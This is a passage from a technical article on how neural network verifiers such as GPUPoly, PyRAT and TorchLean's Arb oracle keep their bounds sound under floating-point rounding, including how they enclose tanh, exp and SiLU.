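- If x* lies between a and b, the range is [x* + 1, max(f(a), f(b))].

| Method | Bounds for SiLU on [−3, 0] | Enclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint evaluation | [−0.1423, 0] | no |
| Each operation separately | [−1.5, 0] | yes |
| Endpoints and turning point | [−0.2785, 0] | yes |

GELU has a minimum of about −0.170 near x = −0.752, so it needs the same treatment. The Gaussian activation exp(−x²) has its maximum at zero. On [−1, 1] both endpoints give 0.368, so endpoint evaluation returns 0.368 as both the lower and upper bound, even though the function reaches 1 at zero.

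A verifier can't store x* exactly, because x* is not a floating-point number. If it were, e^x* = −(1 + x*) would be rational, which the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem rules out. The verifier can instead store the two binary32 numbers on either side of x* and compare a and b with those. It can also store a lower bound for the minimum, such as −0.27846456, which is x* + 1 rounded down. This bound holds on every interval, so the verifier can use it even when it can't tell whether x* lies inside. The endpoint values still need outward rounding.

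The same rule gives the computed range of a correctly rounded SiLU. The program never increases on inputs below x* and never decreases on inputs above it, so its smallest result occurs at one of the two neighbours of x*. Hwang and colleagues point out that σ♯ can be computed efficiently for any activation with finitely many monotone pieces.

Ordinary code for SiLU computes x/(1 + exp(−x)). Because x occurs twice, the computed function need not be monotone on either side of x*. A verifier can instead enclose the range of the exact function and widen it by the program's error bound, as for tanh. The error bound must hold on the whole interval. In binary32, exp(−x) overflows when x is below about −88.72 and the code returns −0, although the exact value of SiLU at −89 is about −2.0 × 10⁻³⁷, which is well within the format's range.

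## Directed rounding in the verifiers GPUPoly and PyRAT

Most of a verifier's work is addition and multiplication, which IEEE 754 requires to be correctly rounded in every mode, so here it doesn't have to trust a library's accuracy. Write RD(s) for s rounded down to a representable number and RU(s) for s rounded up. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then

RD(a + c) ≤ a + c ≤ x + y ≤ b + d ≤ RU(b + d),

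so the two outer numbers enclose the sum. For a fixed weight w, the product wx lies in [RD(wa), RU(wb)] if w is positive and in [RD(wb), RU(wa)] if it is negative. When both factors vary, the extremes are among the four products ac, ad, bc and bd, so the verifier rounds the smallest down and the largest up.

### One neuron with three decimal digits

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant decimal digits. A neuron computes 0.7x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.903, with x₁ in [0.411, 0.613] and x₂ in [0.203, 0.304]. Its output is lowest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, because the weight of x₁ is positive and the weight of x₂ is negative.

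| Step | Exact | To nearest | Directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit: 0.7 × 0.411 | 0.2877 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| −0.6 × 0.304 | −0.1824 | −0.182 | −0.183 |
| Sum of the two | 0.1053 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| Plus 0.903 | 1.0083 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Upper limit: 0.7 × 0.613 | 0.4291 | 0.429 | 0.430 |
| −0.6 × 0.203 | −0.1218 | −0.122 | −0.121 |
| Sum of the two | 0.3073 | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| Plus 0.903 | 1.2103 | 1.21 | 1.22 |

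Rounding to nearest gives [1.01, 1.21], which cuts off both ends of the real range. Directed rounding gives [1.00, 1.22], which contains the real range and is about 9 per cent wider than it. The extra width is far smaller in binary32, where directed rounding moves a bound by less than one part in 8 million per operation.

The verifier also has to round the limits of the input box outward before it starts, because a pixel radius of 0.1 has no exact binary form.

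### Switching the mode or stepping to the next number

A program can get directed results by changing the processor's rounding mode, which C programs do with the function fesetround. Every later addition and multiplication then rounds in the chosen direction until the program changes the mode again. Switching modes for each operation is slow, but a program can avoid most switches by staying in upward mode and storing each lower limit with its sign reversed. This works because RD(s) = −RU(−s) and changing a sign is exact.

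The alternative is to leave the processor in round-to-nearest mode and move each result outward to the next floating-point number, as in the earlier fix for the endpoint values of tanh and exp.

Khun (2026) used stepping to build outward rounding into TensorFlow in *Acceleration of Interval Constraint Satisfaction Problems via Machine Learning Infrastructure*. Of the three designs Khun compared, keeping the lower and upper limits in two separate tensors (arrays of numbers) gave the best trade-off between speed and programming effort. On large expressions, the compiled version could be orders of magnitude faster than established interval software that evaluates one operation at a time.

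Stepping to the next float must follow every operation, but a matrix multiplication in PyTorch or TensorFlow is one call that performs thousands of additions. For example, adding 1 to 2^24 eight times in binary32 under round to nearest gives 2^24, because each 1 is rounded away. One step up from that result gives 2^24 + 2, which is below the true sum of 2^24 + 8. Rounding up at each addition gives 2^24 + 16, which is a valid upper bound.

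A verifier that can't control rounding inside the call can widen the result by an error bound for the whole sum. For n products w_i x_i, added in any order, this bound is slightly more than n × 2^−24 times the sum of all |w_i x_i|, if the hardware rounds each operation correctly and nothing overflows or underflows. With a thousand terms, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times that sum and is usually much larger than the actual error.

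### GPUPoly

GPUPoly, a verifier from 2020, performs directed rounding on a graphics processor. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) built it on an earlier method, DeepPoly, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. DeepPoly bounds each neuron with an interval and with two linear functions of earlier neurons, one from below and one from above.

These functions preserve the dependence between neurons, which plain intervals lose. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each result lies in [−2, 2], so adding these intervals bounds their sum by [−4, 4]. If the verifier substitutes the formulas first, the sum becomes 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. DeepPoly repeats this substitution back through the layers to the input.

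Rounding affects the coefficients of these functions. For a ReLU with input in [−1, 2], the upper function is the line through (−1, 0) and (2, 2). Its slope is 2/3, which binary floating point can't represent exactly. GPUPoly therefore stores each coefficient as an interval and rounds its lower end down and its upper end up in every operation.

Substituting through a layer is a matrix multiplication, with intervals in one matrix and the network's weights in the other. Standard linear algebra libraries don't offer this kind of multiplication, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own multiply-and-add operation. Nvidia's GPUs suit the purpose because each arithmetic instruction specifies its own rounding direction, so there is no global rounding mode to switch.

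Müller and colleagues report that sound rounding doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. GPUPoly still proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds, and was at least 190 times as fast as DeepPoly on a CPU.

The GPUPoly paper also compares it with CROWN-IBP, a GPU verifier without sound rounding. On a network with 48,000 neurons, GPUPoly proved 8,809 of 9,703 images robust, with a median time of 537 microseconds, while CROWN-IBP proved 5,312, with a median of 220 microseconds. Sound rounding accounts for only part of the difference in time, because CROWN-IBP also uses looser bounds that take less computation.

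### Allowing for another order of addition

Müller and colleagues wanted their bounds to hold for the deployed network too, regardless of its rounding mode or order of addition, so GPUPoly also moves the terms of every sum to the next representable number in the safe direction.

Moving each term by one floating-point step is not always enough. In the earlier sum of 2^24 and eight ones, the verifier might add the ones first. To compute the lower limit, it replaces 2^24 by 2^24 − 1 and each 1 by the number just below it, then adds them, rounding down, and gets 2^24 + 6. A network that starts with 2^24 and adds each 1 in turn returns 2^24, which is below that limit.

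If the verifier also starts with 2^24, its bounds are 2^24 − 1 and 2^24 + 18, which contain both the true sum and the network's result. This is consistent with the theorem by Szász and colleagues, which assumes that the verifier and the network add in the same order. Terms that differ this much in size are unusual in a trained network, so the extra step may well be enough in practice, but it doesn't guarantee sound bounds for every order of addition.

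Back-substitution adds a further mismatch because the verifier multiplies the weights of two layers together before applying them to the input, while the network applies one layer after the other. The results are equal in real arithmetic but generally differ in floating point.

### PyRAT

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a verifier that the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019. PyRAT came second in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2024.

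PyRAT's sound mode rounds each operation in the most pessimistic direction, so that every real result lies between two computed numbers. This is meant to bound the network evaluated in real arithmetic rather than the deployed one. For matrix products on boxes, PyRAT splits the weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻. If a and b hold the lower and upper limits of the inputs, the lower limits of the product are W⁺a + W⁻b and the upper limits are W⁺b + W⁻a.

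Some of PyRAT's bounds require solving an optimisation problem. PyRAT can describe a neuron's value as β + Σ_j α_j ε_j, where the variables ε_j lie in [−1, 1] and also satisfy inequalities Σ_j A_kj ε_j + b_k ≥ 0. The tightest lower bound is the solution of a linear program. Lemesle and colleagues avoid ordinary solvers here because these are often unsound, and use the fact that for any numbers λ_k ≥ 0 the expression

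β − Σ_k λ_k b_k − Σ_j |α_j − Σ_k λ_k A_kj|

is a valid lower bound. The search for good values of λ_k can therefore use ordinary arithmetic, because a poor choice only loosens the bound. Directed rounding matters only when the verifier evaluates the expression for the values it has chosen.

In a project with Airbus, PyRAT verified networks that use 8-bit integers. Most of the matrix multiplication in these networks is exact because it uses integer arithmetic, and PyRAT bounds the rounding in the remaining floating-point steps.

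### Why PyRAT's sound mode needs a CPU

PyRAT's sound mode works only on a CPU, and users can turn it off for speed. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that PyRAT loses soundness with respect to real arithmetic on a GPU, where it runs through PyTorch and can't change the rounding mode. They used a GPU for their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The best configuration proved 32 of 100 robustness properties, but without the sound mode's guarantee.

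Tsao and Talbot's July 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, traces the problem to PyTorch, which gives programs no control over rounding. GPUs do support directed rounding, as GPUPoly shows. A version of PyRAT with its own GPU code could round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and one that stayed within PyTorch could move each endpoint outward or add an error bound.

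Tsao and Talbot also ran PyRAT on nine small test problems with a limit of five minutes each. In sound mode on the CPU, it finished one. On the GPU, it finished three, but two of those verdicts were wrong. Tsao and Talbot attribute the slow CPU runs to frequent switching of the rounding mode. The experiment doesn't show how much time the switching took, because it has no CPU run with sound mode off, and a GPU would be faster for other reasons too.

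### What other verifiers do by default

According to Lemesle and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024. It runs on PyTorch, so its additions and multiplications round to nearest. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the verifier's settings and defaults for MATLAB users, and none of them selects a rounding direction or a sound mode.

The list may not cover everything in alpha-beta-CROWN itself, but nothing on it lets a MATLAB user request outward rounding. By default the verifier may also use non-deterministic algorithms, which can change the order of additions from one run to the next. Tsao and Talbot disabled the verifier's attacks, which look for counterexamples before the proof begins, and found that its default search gave inconsistent verdicts.

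ERAN is a collection of verifiers that includes DeepPoly and GPUPoly. Its documentation describes it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the external solver that two of its methods use for linear and mixed-integer programs.

Tsao and Talbot solved a system of equations in sines and cosines with Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, and compared the solution with guaranteed boxes from the interval solver IBEX. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the matching box, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Errors this small rarely matter in engineering, but a solver that makes them doesn't return proven bounds.

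Their own verifier, JET, uses directed rounding on both CPUs and GPUs. It gave no wrong answers on the nine problems, but this is weak evidence that its proofs are sound, because JET answered only two of the problems, both with counterexamples, and never reported a property as proved.

### Rounding up inside tanh

Even when a verifier uses directed rounding for arithmetic, setting the mode to round up and calling the library's tanh at the upper end of an interval does not always give a sound upper limit. The mode applies to every operation inside the function, and rounding some of them up lowers the final result.

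For example, TorchLean computes tanh x for positive x as 1 − 2/(exp(2x) + 1). Suppose a library uses this formula in binary32 and its exp is correctly rounded in every mode. At x = 0.5 the steps are as follows.

| Step | Every step rounded down | Every step rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| exp(1) | 11,401,300/2^22 | 11,401,301/2^22 |
| Add 1 | 15,595,604/2^22 | 15,595,605/2^22 |
| Divide 2 by the sum | 9,024,176/2^24 | 9,024,177/2^24 |
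| Subtract from 1 | 15,506,080/2^25 | 15,506,078/2^25 |

The true value of tanh(0.5) is about 15,506,078.73/2^25. The result computed with rounding up is below this value, and the one computed with rounding down is above it. If a verifier used the rounded-down result as the lower bound and the rounded-up result as the upper bound, the lower bound would be above the upper one.

The division causes the reversal. Rounding the quotient up makes the final difference smaller, so an upper bound for tanh needs the quotient rounded down. Interval arithmetic handles this correctly because it sets the rounding direction separately for each step. Applied to the same formula, it gives the bounds 15,506,078/2^25 and 15,506,080/2^25, which enclose the true value. The verifier has to evaluate the formula itself to do this, because a caller can set only one rounding mode for a call to tanh.

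A verifier that uses directed rounding also still needs a reliable exp. Libraries usually compute exp from a polynomial that only approximates it, and changing the rounding mode does not remove the approximation error. For example, the sum of the series 1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … up to 1/8! falls short of e by about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ even in exact arithmetic. In binary32, rounding up throughout raises the sum by less than 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the result is still below e.

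Real libraries use much more accurate polynomials, with errors well below the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers. Even an error that small can put the result on the wrong side of the true value, and rounding up doesn't remove the error. A library may also switch to round to nearest inside the function and restore the old mode afterwards. The calls with rounding down and rounding up then return the same number.

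A library's statement that it supports a rounding mode therefore doesn't guarantee that its functions round correctly in that mode. musl's *Mathematical Library* page lists all four modes as supported, but musl's tanhf can be wrong by more than two ulps even under round to nearest. AMD's tanhf returns 1 under rounding toward zero for an input whose tanh is below 1.

Changing the rounding mode works if someone has proved that the function returns correct results under directed rounding. CORE-MATH's correctly rounded functions are suitable because they support all four IEEE rounding modes, according to the slides *Floating-Point Training Module 4 Elementary Function Approximation*.

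Such a proof has to bound the distance between the polynomial and the true function, as well as the rounding error in evaluating the polynomial. *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* lists Gappa, a tool that produces certified bounds, for the rounding error.

On Nvidia's GPUs, a program can choose the rounding direction for each addition, multiplication, division and square root, but CUDA provides no directed versions of tanhf or expf. A GPU verifier therefore has to widen the results of these two functions by the library's error bound, or compute them with its own code.

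### How the verifiers bound tanh, the sigmoid and exp

GPUPoly doesn't bound tanh or exp. Müller and colleagues restrict it to affine and ReLU layers, where directed rounding of arithmetic is enough for soundness over the real numbers.

DeepPoly and ERAN do handle tanh and the sigmoid. DeepPoly's floating-point rules represent the value of tanh at each end of the input interval as an interval, with the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up. This requirement is correct, but it depends on a routine that can supply those limits. ERAN is therefore sound for tanh under floating point only if its tanh routine supplies them.

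Rounding can also distort the slopes of the linear bounds on narrow intervals. Between 1 and 1 + 2^−22, the line through the endpoints of the tanh curve has a slope of about 0.42, but the computed slope is 0.25 when both tanh values are correctly rounded to binary32. DeepPoly checks for lines that rounding has made unreliable and uses a box instead.

Code in PyTorch often has no protection against rounding errors. The verification library boundlab computes its bounding lines for tanh with the ordinary torch.tanh and describes them as sound. They are sound in exact arithmetic, but torch.tanh can round in either direction, so a computed line may end up on the wrong side of the curve.

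In their published description of PyRAT, Lemesle and colleagues bound an increasing function f on [a, b] by [f(a), f(b)], a rule that would cover exp and tanh. (They list the sigmoid among functions that are not monotone, although it is increasing.) They don't say how PyRAT rounds f(a) and f(b).

They are more specific about linear bounds for the sigmoid, σ. PyRAT takes the slope of the line through the curve's endpoints at l and u,

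s = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l),

finds the points where the curve is furthest above and below that line, and encloses the curve in a band with the same slope. A rounding error in s does no harm by itself, because a band of any slope is sound if it is wide enough. The width, however, depends on computed values of σ at the two furthest points. If the value at the upper one is too low, the band can miss the top of the curve. Lemesle and colleagues don't say whether the sound mode rounds these values outward, or which exp it uses to compute them.

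The PyRAT paper also defines tanh as 2σ(2x) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, but doesn't specify whether the program computes it that way. Under round to nearest, this formula would be a poor choice near zero. At x = 2^−26, σ(2x) is about ½ + 2^−27, which binary32 rounds to ½, so the formula returns 0. The true value is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and raising the upper limit from 0 to the next number gives only 2^−149, which is still too low. Rounding the sigmoid up gives a limit of 2^−23, which is safe. PyRAT is closed-source, so outsiders can't check these points in its code.

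## Arb and other libraries that return proven bounds

Some libraries return an error bound with every value of exp or tanh. A verifier that calls one of them doesn't rely on the accuracy of the system's math library. Arb is one such library, and it supplies the rigorous rows in TorchLean's tutorial. Fredrik Johansson wrote it in C, mainly for number theory and computer algebra. According to Arb's *Using ball arithmetic*, it became part of the larger FLINT library in 2023.

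### A midpoint and a radius

Arb represents a real number by a ball [m ± r], which contains every number from m − r to m + r. According to its manual, each function must return a ball that contains the exact result for every choice of points from the input balls. A ball of radius zero is an exact number, so a binary32 endpoint can enter the calculation without error.

A ball's midpoint can have as many digits as the caller asks for. Its radius has only 30 binary digits, according to python-flint's *arb*, which documents Arb's Python interface. An error bound rarely needs more, as long as Arb rounds it up. *Arb* (Johansson, 2016) gives the example of π as 3.14159265358979323846264338328 ± 1.07 × 10⁻³⁰. According to FLINT's *Feature overview*, interval arithmetic with two full-precision endpoints takes about twice as much computation as ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whereas ball arithmetic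 takes hardly more at high precision.

Arb's output contains the true value at any precision, and the chosen precision affects only how narrow that output is. Johansson's example is sin(π + e^−10000), which is about −1.1 × 10^−4343. At 64 bits, the error in π is far larger than e^−10000, so Arb returns a ball around zero with a radius of 6 × 10^−19. The ball contains the answer but is too wide to determine its sign. The program doubles the precision until the result has 53 accurate bits, which happens on the ninth attempt, at 16,384 bits.

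### How Arb computes exp

Take exp(1) at 200 bits. Johansson (2014), in *Efficient implementation of elementary functions in the medium-precision range*, describes a method that shrinks the argument until a short series is enough:

1. Subtract a multiple of ln 2. Since 1 = ln 2 + 0.306852819…, exp(1) is 2 · exp(0.306852819…), and doubling is exact.
2. Use a table. Arb stores exp(i/256) for i from 0 to 177. Here i is 78, and 78/256 = 0.3046875 leaves w = 0.002165319….
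3. Sum the Taylor series 1 + w + w²/2 + w³/6 + … for exp(w), stopping after a fixed number of terms.
4. Multiply the parts: 2 × 1.356201124 × 1.002167665 = 2.718281828.

Stopping the series after four terms leaves a remainder whose first term is w⁴/24, or about 9.2 × 10⁻¹³. Each later term is more than 2,000 times smaller than the one before, so the whole remainder is less than 1.001 times its first term. After 18 terms, the remainder is below 10⁻⁶³.

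Rounding adds further errors. Arb does this part in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is a multiple of one small unit, here 2^−256, and additions need no rounding. If X and Y are off by at most ε₁ and ε₂, their product is off by at most

|Y| ε₁ + |X| ε₂ + ε₁ε₂ + 1 unit,

where the last unit comes from dropping the extra digits. Suppose that w is off by at most 1 unit because the stored ln 2 is inexact, that summing the series adds at most 2 units, and that the table value is off by at most 1. The product of the table value and the series is then off by at most about 6.1 units, and doubling it gives an error of around 10⁻⁷⁶. Johansson proved the error bounds for the series with a script that follows the largest possible error through each step, for every permitted number of terms.

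Arb adds the remainder, these errors and the error from rounding the midpoint to 200 bits, then rounds the sum up to get the radius. The error from rounding the midpoint, around 10⁻⁶⁰, makes up most of the radius.

If the input has a radius r of its own, the output must also cover exp(x) for every x between m − r and m + r. The curve is steeper on the right, so the value furthest from exp(m) is exp(m + r), and the extra radius is

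exp(m + r) − exp(m) = exp(m) · (exp(r) − 1).

For small r, this adds very little excess width. At m = 1 and r = 10⁻⁹, the ball's lower end is only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ below the true minimum. For the input interval [0, 1], which is the ball [0.5 ± 0.5], the same rule gives about [0.58, 2.72], although the true minimum of exp there is 1.

The code for exp in *flint-sys 0.9.0* (Johansson, 2014), a package containing FLINT's source, avoids this loss. If the ball's radius is at least 2^−20 and its midpoint is of moderate size, the code bounds exp at both ends of the ball and builds a new ball that contains both bounds. It computes the bounds with the short numbers Arb uses for radii, so they are accurate to about nine decimal digits, slightly more than binary32.

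### How Arb computes tanh

Arb gets tanh from the exponential, with a formula that depends on the midpoint. The source in *flint3-sys 3.5.1* (Johansson, 2013) uses

tanh x = (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1)

if the midpoint is between −2 and 2. For larger positive midpoints it uses 1 − 2e^(−2x)/(1 + e^(−2x)), and for larger negative ones the mirror image.

When x is near zero, e^(2x) is close to 1, and subtracting 1 cancels most of its digits. With x = 0.001 and six significant decimal digits, e^0.002 rounds to 1.00200, subtracting 1 leaves 0.00200, and dividing by 2.00200 gives 0.000999001. The correct value of tanh(0.001) is 0.000999999667, so the result is 0.1 per cent too low.

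Ball arithmetic would still enclose the right answer, because the exponential's rounding error of up to 0.000005 is included in the radius. But after the subtraction, that radius is 0.25 per cent of the midpoint. Arb therefore calls expm1, which computes e^y − 1 directly with full relative accuracy. In the example, expm1(0.002) is 0.00200200 to six digits, and dividing by 2.00200 gives 0.00100000, which is correct to six digits.

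For large x the second formula subtracts a small number from 1, which is harmless. At x = 10 that number is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, so a 200-bit ball lies entirely below 1, which proves that tanh(10) < 1. Beyond about x = 70 the difference from 1 is smaller than the rounding error at 200 bits, and the ball extends slightly above 1. After rounding such a ball outward, a verifier should still replace an upper limit above 1 with 1.

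### An enclosure of tanh on [−0.25, 0.25]

The input interval is the ball [0 ± 0.25], which we could pass to Arb's tanh in a single call. Arb computes y = −2x, which lies in [0 ± 0.5], and bounds e^y − 1 over that ball by −0.3935 and 0.6487. The denominator, e^y + 1, is 2 more, so it lies between 1.6065 and 2.6487.

Arb then divides as if the numerator and denominator could vary independently. The largest numerator over the smallest denominator is 0.6487/1.6065, or about 0.404, although no single y produces both. Applying the division error rule in Arb's manual and then changing the sign gives a range from about −0.404 to 0.284. A sharper division could lower the upper bound to 0.245, but the lower bound would remain at −0.404.

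The result encloses the real range but is 40 per cent wider. On [−0.5, 0.5] the same calculation gives a lower limit of about −1.26, which is below any value tanh can take. Johansson designed Arb for narrow balls, where such errors are negligible, rather than for finding the range of a function over a wide interval.

A bound on the derivative gives much tighter limits. Arb's *General formulas and bounds* includes the rule that f(x + a) differs from f(x) by at most |a| times the largest absolute slope of f between x and x + a. The slope of tanh is never more than 1 and tanh(0) is 0, so on this interval tanh stays between −0.25 and 0.25. These limits are only 2 per cent too wide.

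Since tanh is increasing, the best method is to evaluate it at a and b separately, entering each as a ball of radius zero. If the output balls contain tanh(a) and tanh(b) respectively, then the lower end of the first and the upper end of the second bound tanh on all of [a, b]. These bounds account for rounding error, which ordinary endpoint evaluation ignores.

At x = 0.25 the steps are:

1. expm1(−0.5) = −0.393469340287…
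2. Adding 2 gives 1.606530659712…
3. The quotient is −0.244918662403…, and changing the sign gives tanh(0.25).

At 200 bits the radius is around 10⁻⁶⁰. To get a binary32 upper bound from the ball, we add the radius to the midpoint and round up. The sum is about 16,436,213.21/2^26, which rounds up to 16,436,214/2^26. The lower bound is the negative of this value.

| Method | Bounds for tanh on [−0.25, 0.25] | Enclosure? |
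|---|---|---|
| Endpoint evaluation in binary32 | ±0.2449186593 | no |
| One wide ball | −0.404 to 0.284 | yes |
| Bound on the slope | ±0.25 | yes |
| Two thin balls, rounded outward | ±0.2449186742 | yes |

The exact limits are ±0.2449186624. Moving each endpoint value outward to the next binary32 number gives the same interval as the two thin balls here, but on [−0.5, 0.5] it gives an interval wider than necessary. The ball shows on which side of each binary32 number the true value lies, so the verifier can move a limit only as far as necessary.

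Arb can round an upper bound upward to 24 bits, which gives a binary32 bound directly when the result is in binary32's normal range. But Arb's exponents have no fixed range, so it bounds exp(90) by finite numbers near 1.2 × 10³⁹. These are too large for binary32, and the verifier has to replace the upper one by +inf. Results in the subnormal range must be rounded outward to multiples of 2^−149 instead of to 24 bits.

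Arb also has no ball for a half-infinite interval. A ball with infinite radius represents the whole real line, and Arb returns the whole line again for exp of that ball, losing the fact that exp is positive. A verifier that allows infinite endpoints has to handle them before it calls Arb.

### TorchLean's oracle

TorchLean sends the Python script that calls Arb the function's name, the interval's endpoints, the working precision and the number of digits to print. General requests default to 200 bits of precision and 50 printed digits.

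The limits are decimal strings, so the program that sends them has to write out every digit. The binary32 number closest to 0.1 is exactly 0.100000001490116119384765625. If the program sends "0.1" as the upper limit instead, Arb bounds the function only up to about 0.1 and omits the last 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the input interval.

The three integers in the answer, mid, rad and exp, stand for the interval from (mid − rad) · 10^exp to (mid + rad) · 10^exp. A short answer for tanh(0.25) might have mid = 24491866240370913, rad = 1 and exp = −17, which gives the interval from 0.24491866240370912 to 0.24491866240370914. Lean turns the integers into exact fractions, so comparing the bound with a binary32 number introduces no new error. The script sends the integers as strings too, because its data format, JSON, can cause trouble with very large numbers.

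Arb's conversion function returns three zeros both for a ball that is exactly zero and for an infinite ball, which can arise from division by an interval that contains zero. If the script passed on the zeros from an infinite ball, Lean would read them as the interval [0, 0], even though the ball gives no bound. The script therefore has to reject infinite balls before it encodes them.

TorchLean's *NN.Floats.Arb* lists tight bounds for monotone functions as one use of the oracle. George and colleagues' early results suggest that the oracle doesn't simply pass the whole input ball to tanh. The runtime endpoint box for tanh on [−0.5, 0.5] contained Arb's interval, which would be impossible if Arb's lower limit were −1.26. The script presumably evaluates the two endpoints separately.

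A program can also pass a whole expression, or a small neural network with a box of inputs, to a library such as Arb and get bounds on the output. The balls in this calculation are as wide as the neurons' intervals, so the bounds may be much too wide unless the program also uses monotonicity inside the network.

### What a user of the oracle has to trust

Lean doesn't prove Arb's bounds, so a theorem that relies on one has to assume the bound is correct. TorchLean's *External Tools and FFI* therefore treats Arb as an external oracle unless Lean independently checks the returned certificate. The result repeats the function name, precision and input ball from the request, so a program can check that the two match, but this check can't detect a wrong value of tanh.

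The user has to trust Arb's code for exp and tanh, the GMP integer arithmetic library that Arb uses, the Python interface and script, the compiler and the processor. If the result is converted back to binary32, the user also has to trust the code that rounds it outward, unless that code has been proved correct in Lean.

Much of the mathematics behind the code has also not been checked by machine. Johansson did the complete error analysis for the elementary functions by hand, with some exhaustive computations, and compared millions of random values with another library, MPFR. By 2016 Arb had about 650 test programs. A typical one computes the same quantity in two ways for between a thousand and a million random inputs, then checks that the resulting balls overlap. Such tests would probably expose a formula that is wrong for many inputs, but they can miss an error that occurs at only a few.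 Johansson therefore called for a formally verified version, which he thought was feasible. A proof assistant can also bound exp and tanh itself, without an oracle.

### MPFR and a verifier for contraction metrics

MPFR computes exp, tanh and other functions to any number of bits and rounds the results correctly in any requested direction. For tanh(0.25) at 24 bits, it returns 16,436,213/2^26 when rounding down and 16,436,214/2^26 when rounding up. MPFR applies the rounding direction to the final result, not to each step inside the function, so it avoids the reversed bounds that can occur when a program switches the processor's rounding mode and calls an ordinary tanh.

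MPFR also handles saturation well. The value of tanh(10000) agrees with 1 for about 28,852 binary digits, so a program that kept adding precision would have to compute all of them to determine which way to round. MPFR detects such inputs and quickly returns either 1 or the floating-point number just below it, depending on the rounding direction.

Bugs can make a library that promises correct rounding return wrong results. Johansson used Arb to build alternative versions of MPFR's functions, which raise the precision until Arb's ball determines the rounded result. Comparing the two on random inputs exposed wrong results in MPFR 3.1.3 for square roots, Bessel functions and the Riemann zeta function. These errors occurred at ordinary inputs and precisions, and MPFR's developers soon fixed them.

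*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses MPFR in a verifier for contraction metrics. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories of a dynamical system approach each other. In one experiment, a network with six tanh neurons supplies the metric, and the verifier must prove an inequality involving tanh and its derivatives over a whole region.

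The verifier treats the network's stored 64-bit parameters as exact real numbers. After each basic floating-point operation it moves the limits to the adjacent numbers, as in the stepping method, and it gets transcendental functions from MPFR with directed rounding. For large batches, it calls MPFR only at the points of a table and interpolates linearly between them. If the points are a distance h apart, the interpolation error of a function u is at most

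h² · max |u″| / 8.

The second derivative of tanh has absolute value at most 4/(3√3), or about 0.77. With points 1/1,024 apart, the interpolation error is therefore at most about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the verifier can widen the interpolated value by that amount. Halving the spacing divides this bound by four.

Ordinary floating-point calculations can rule out a candidate metric, but accepting one requires outward-rounded bounds. An overflow or an invalid interval operation makes the proof fail, so a NaN can't be mistaken for success. Preciado states the remaining assumptions, which are that MPFR rounds as documented and that the processor rounds 64-bit operations to nearest and keeps subnormal numbers. The published experiments include tests of these assumptions, but the tests can't prove that they hold for every input.

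The verifier approved the networks from 13 of 20 training runs on a grid of 8,001 by 8,001 points. A round of verification took a median of 11.3 seconds on an Apple M3 Max, compared with 1.41 seconds for training. These times include all the interval calculations, so they don't show what MPFR contributed. (A constant metric satisfies the same inequality, so the task didn't need a neural network.)

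Johansson timed the functions themselves on an Intel i7-2600S processor, where the system's double-precision exp took 0.045 microseconds. The MPFR times below are calculated from the speed ratios Johansson reports.

| Precision of exp | Arb, microseconds | MPFR 3.1.2, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 53 bits | 0.27 | about 2.5 |
| 128 bits | 0.48 | about 3.3 |
| 256 bits | 0.83 | about 4.6 |

At double precision, Arb took six times as long as the ordinary library. A network with a million tanh neurons needs two million evaluations, which would take Arb at least 1.7 seconds at 256 bits on that processor. GPUPoly verifies a ReLU network of about that size in 34.5 milliseconds. Using 53 bits would reduce Arb's time to roughly half a second and still give more than enough precision for binary32. TorchLean's oracle is slower than Arb because it starts a Python process for each request, but this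 hardly matters in a tutorial that bounds a few functions.

### Bounds built on the ordinary library

The built-in exp is fast and usually accurate, but its developers rarely prove a bound on its error. *Rigorous and Portable Standard Functions* (Rump, 2001) describes a method that doesn't need such a proof, because it calls the built-in function only at a fixed set of reference points where a slower calculation has already bounded the error.

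For exp in double precision, let X be an input. The method first splits off the integer part, then cuts the rest off after 14 binary digits, which leaves a small difference d:

exp(X) = exp(integer part) · exp(reference point) · exp(d), with 0 ≤ d < 2^−14.

The method splits the exponential into three factors. It takes the first, the exponential of an integer, from a table that stores each value as a sum of two numbers plus bounds. It computes the second with the built-in exp and approximates the third by 1 + d + d²/2 + d³/6, with an error of less than 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. It then combines the parts twice, rounding every step towards a lower bound the first time and towards an upper bound the second time.

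A setup program compares the built-in function with an 80-bit interval calculation at every reference point. On Rump's computer, the largest relative errors were 1.26 × 10⁻¹⁶ for exp and 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁶ for tanh. The setup took about 30 minutes in slow Matlab code on a 300 MHz Pentium. It has to run only once for each architecture and library. Copying the error constants to another machine is unsafe because the same library can return different results on two Intel processors.

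Between 0 and 1, tanh uses the addition formula

tanh(p + d) = (tanh p + tanh d)/(1 + tanh p · tanh d),

where p is a reference point and a short series bounds tanh d. From 1 upwards, the method computes 1 − 2/(exp(2x) + 1) from its own bounds for exp. If the built-in tanh were badly wrong at some input that is not a reference point, the method would never notice, and its bounds would still be correct.

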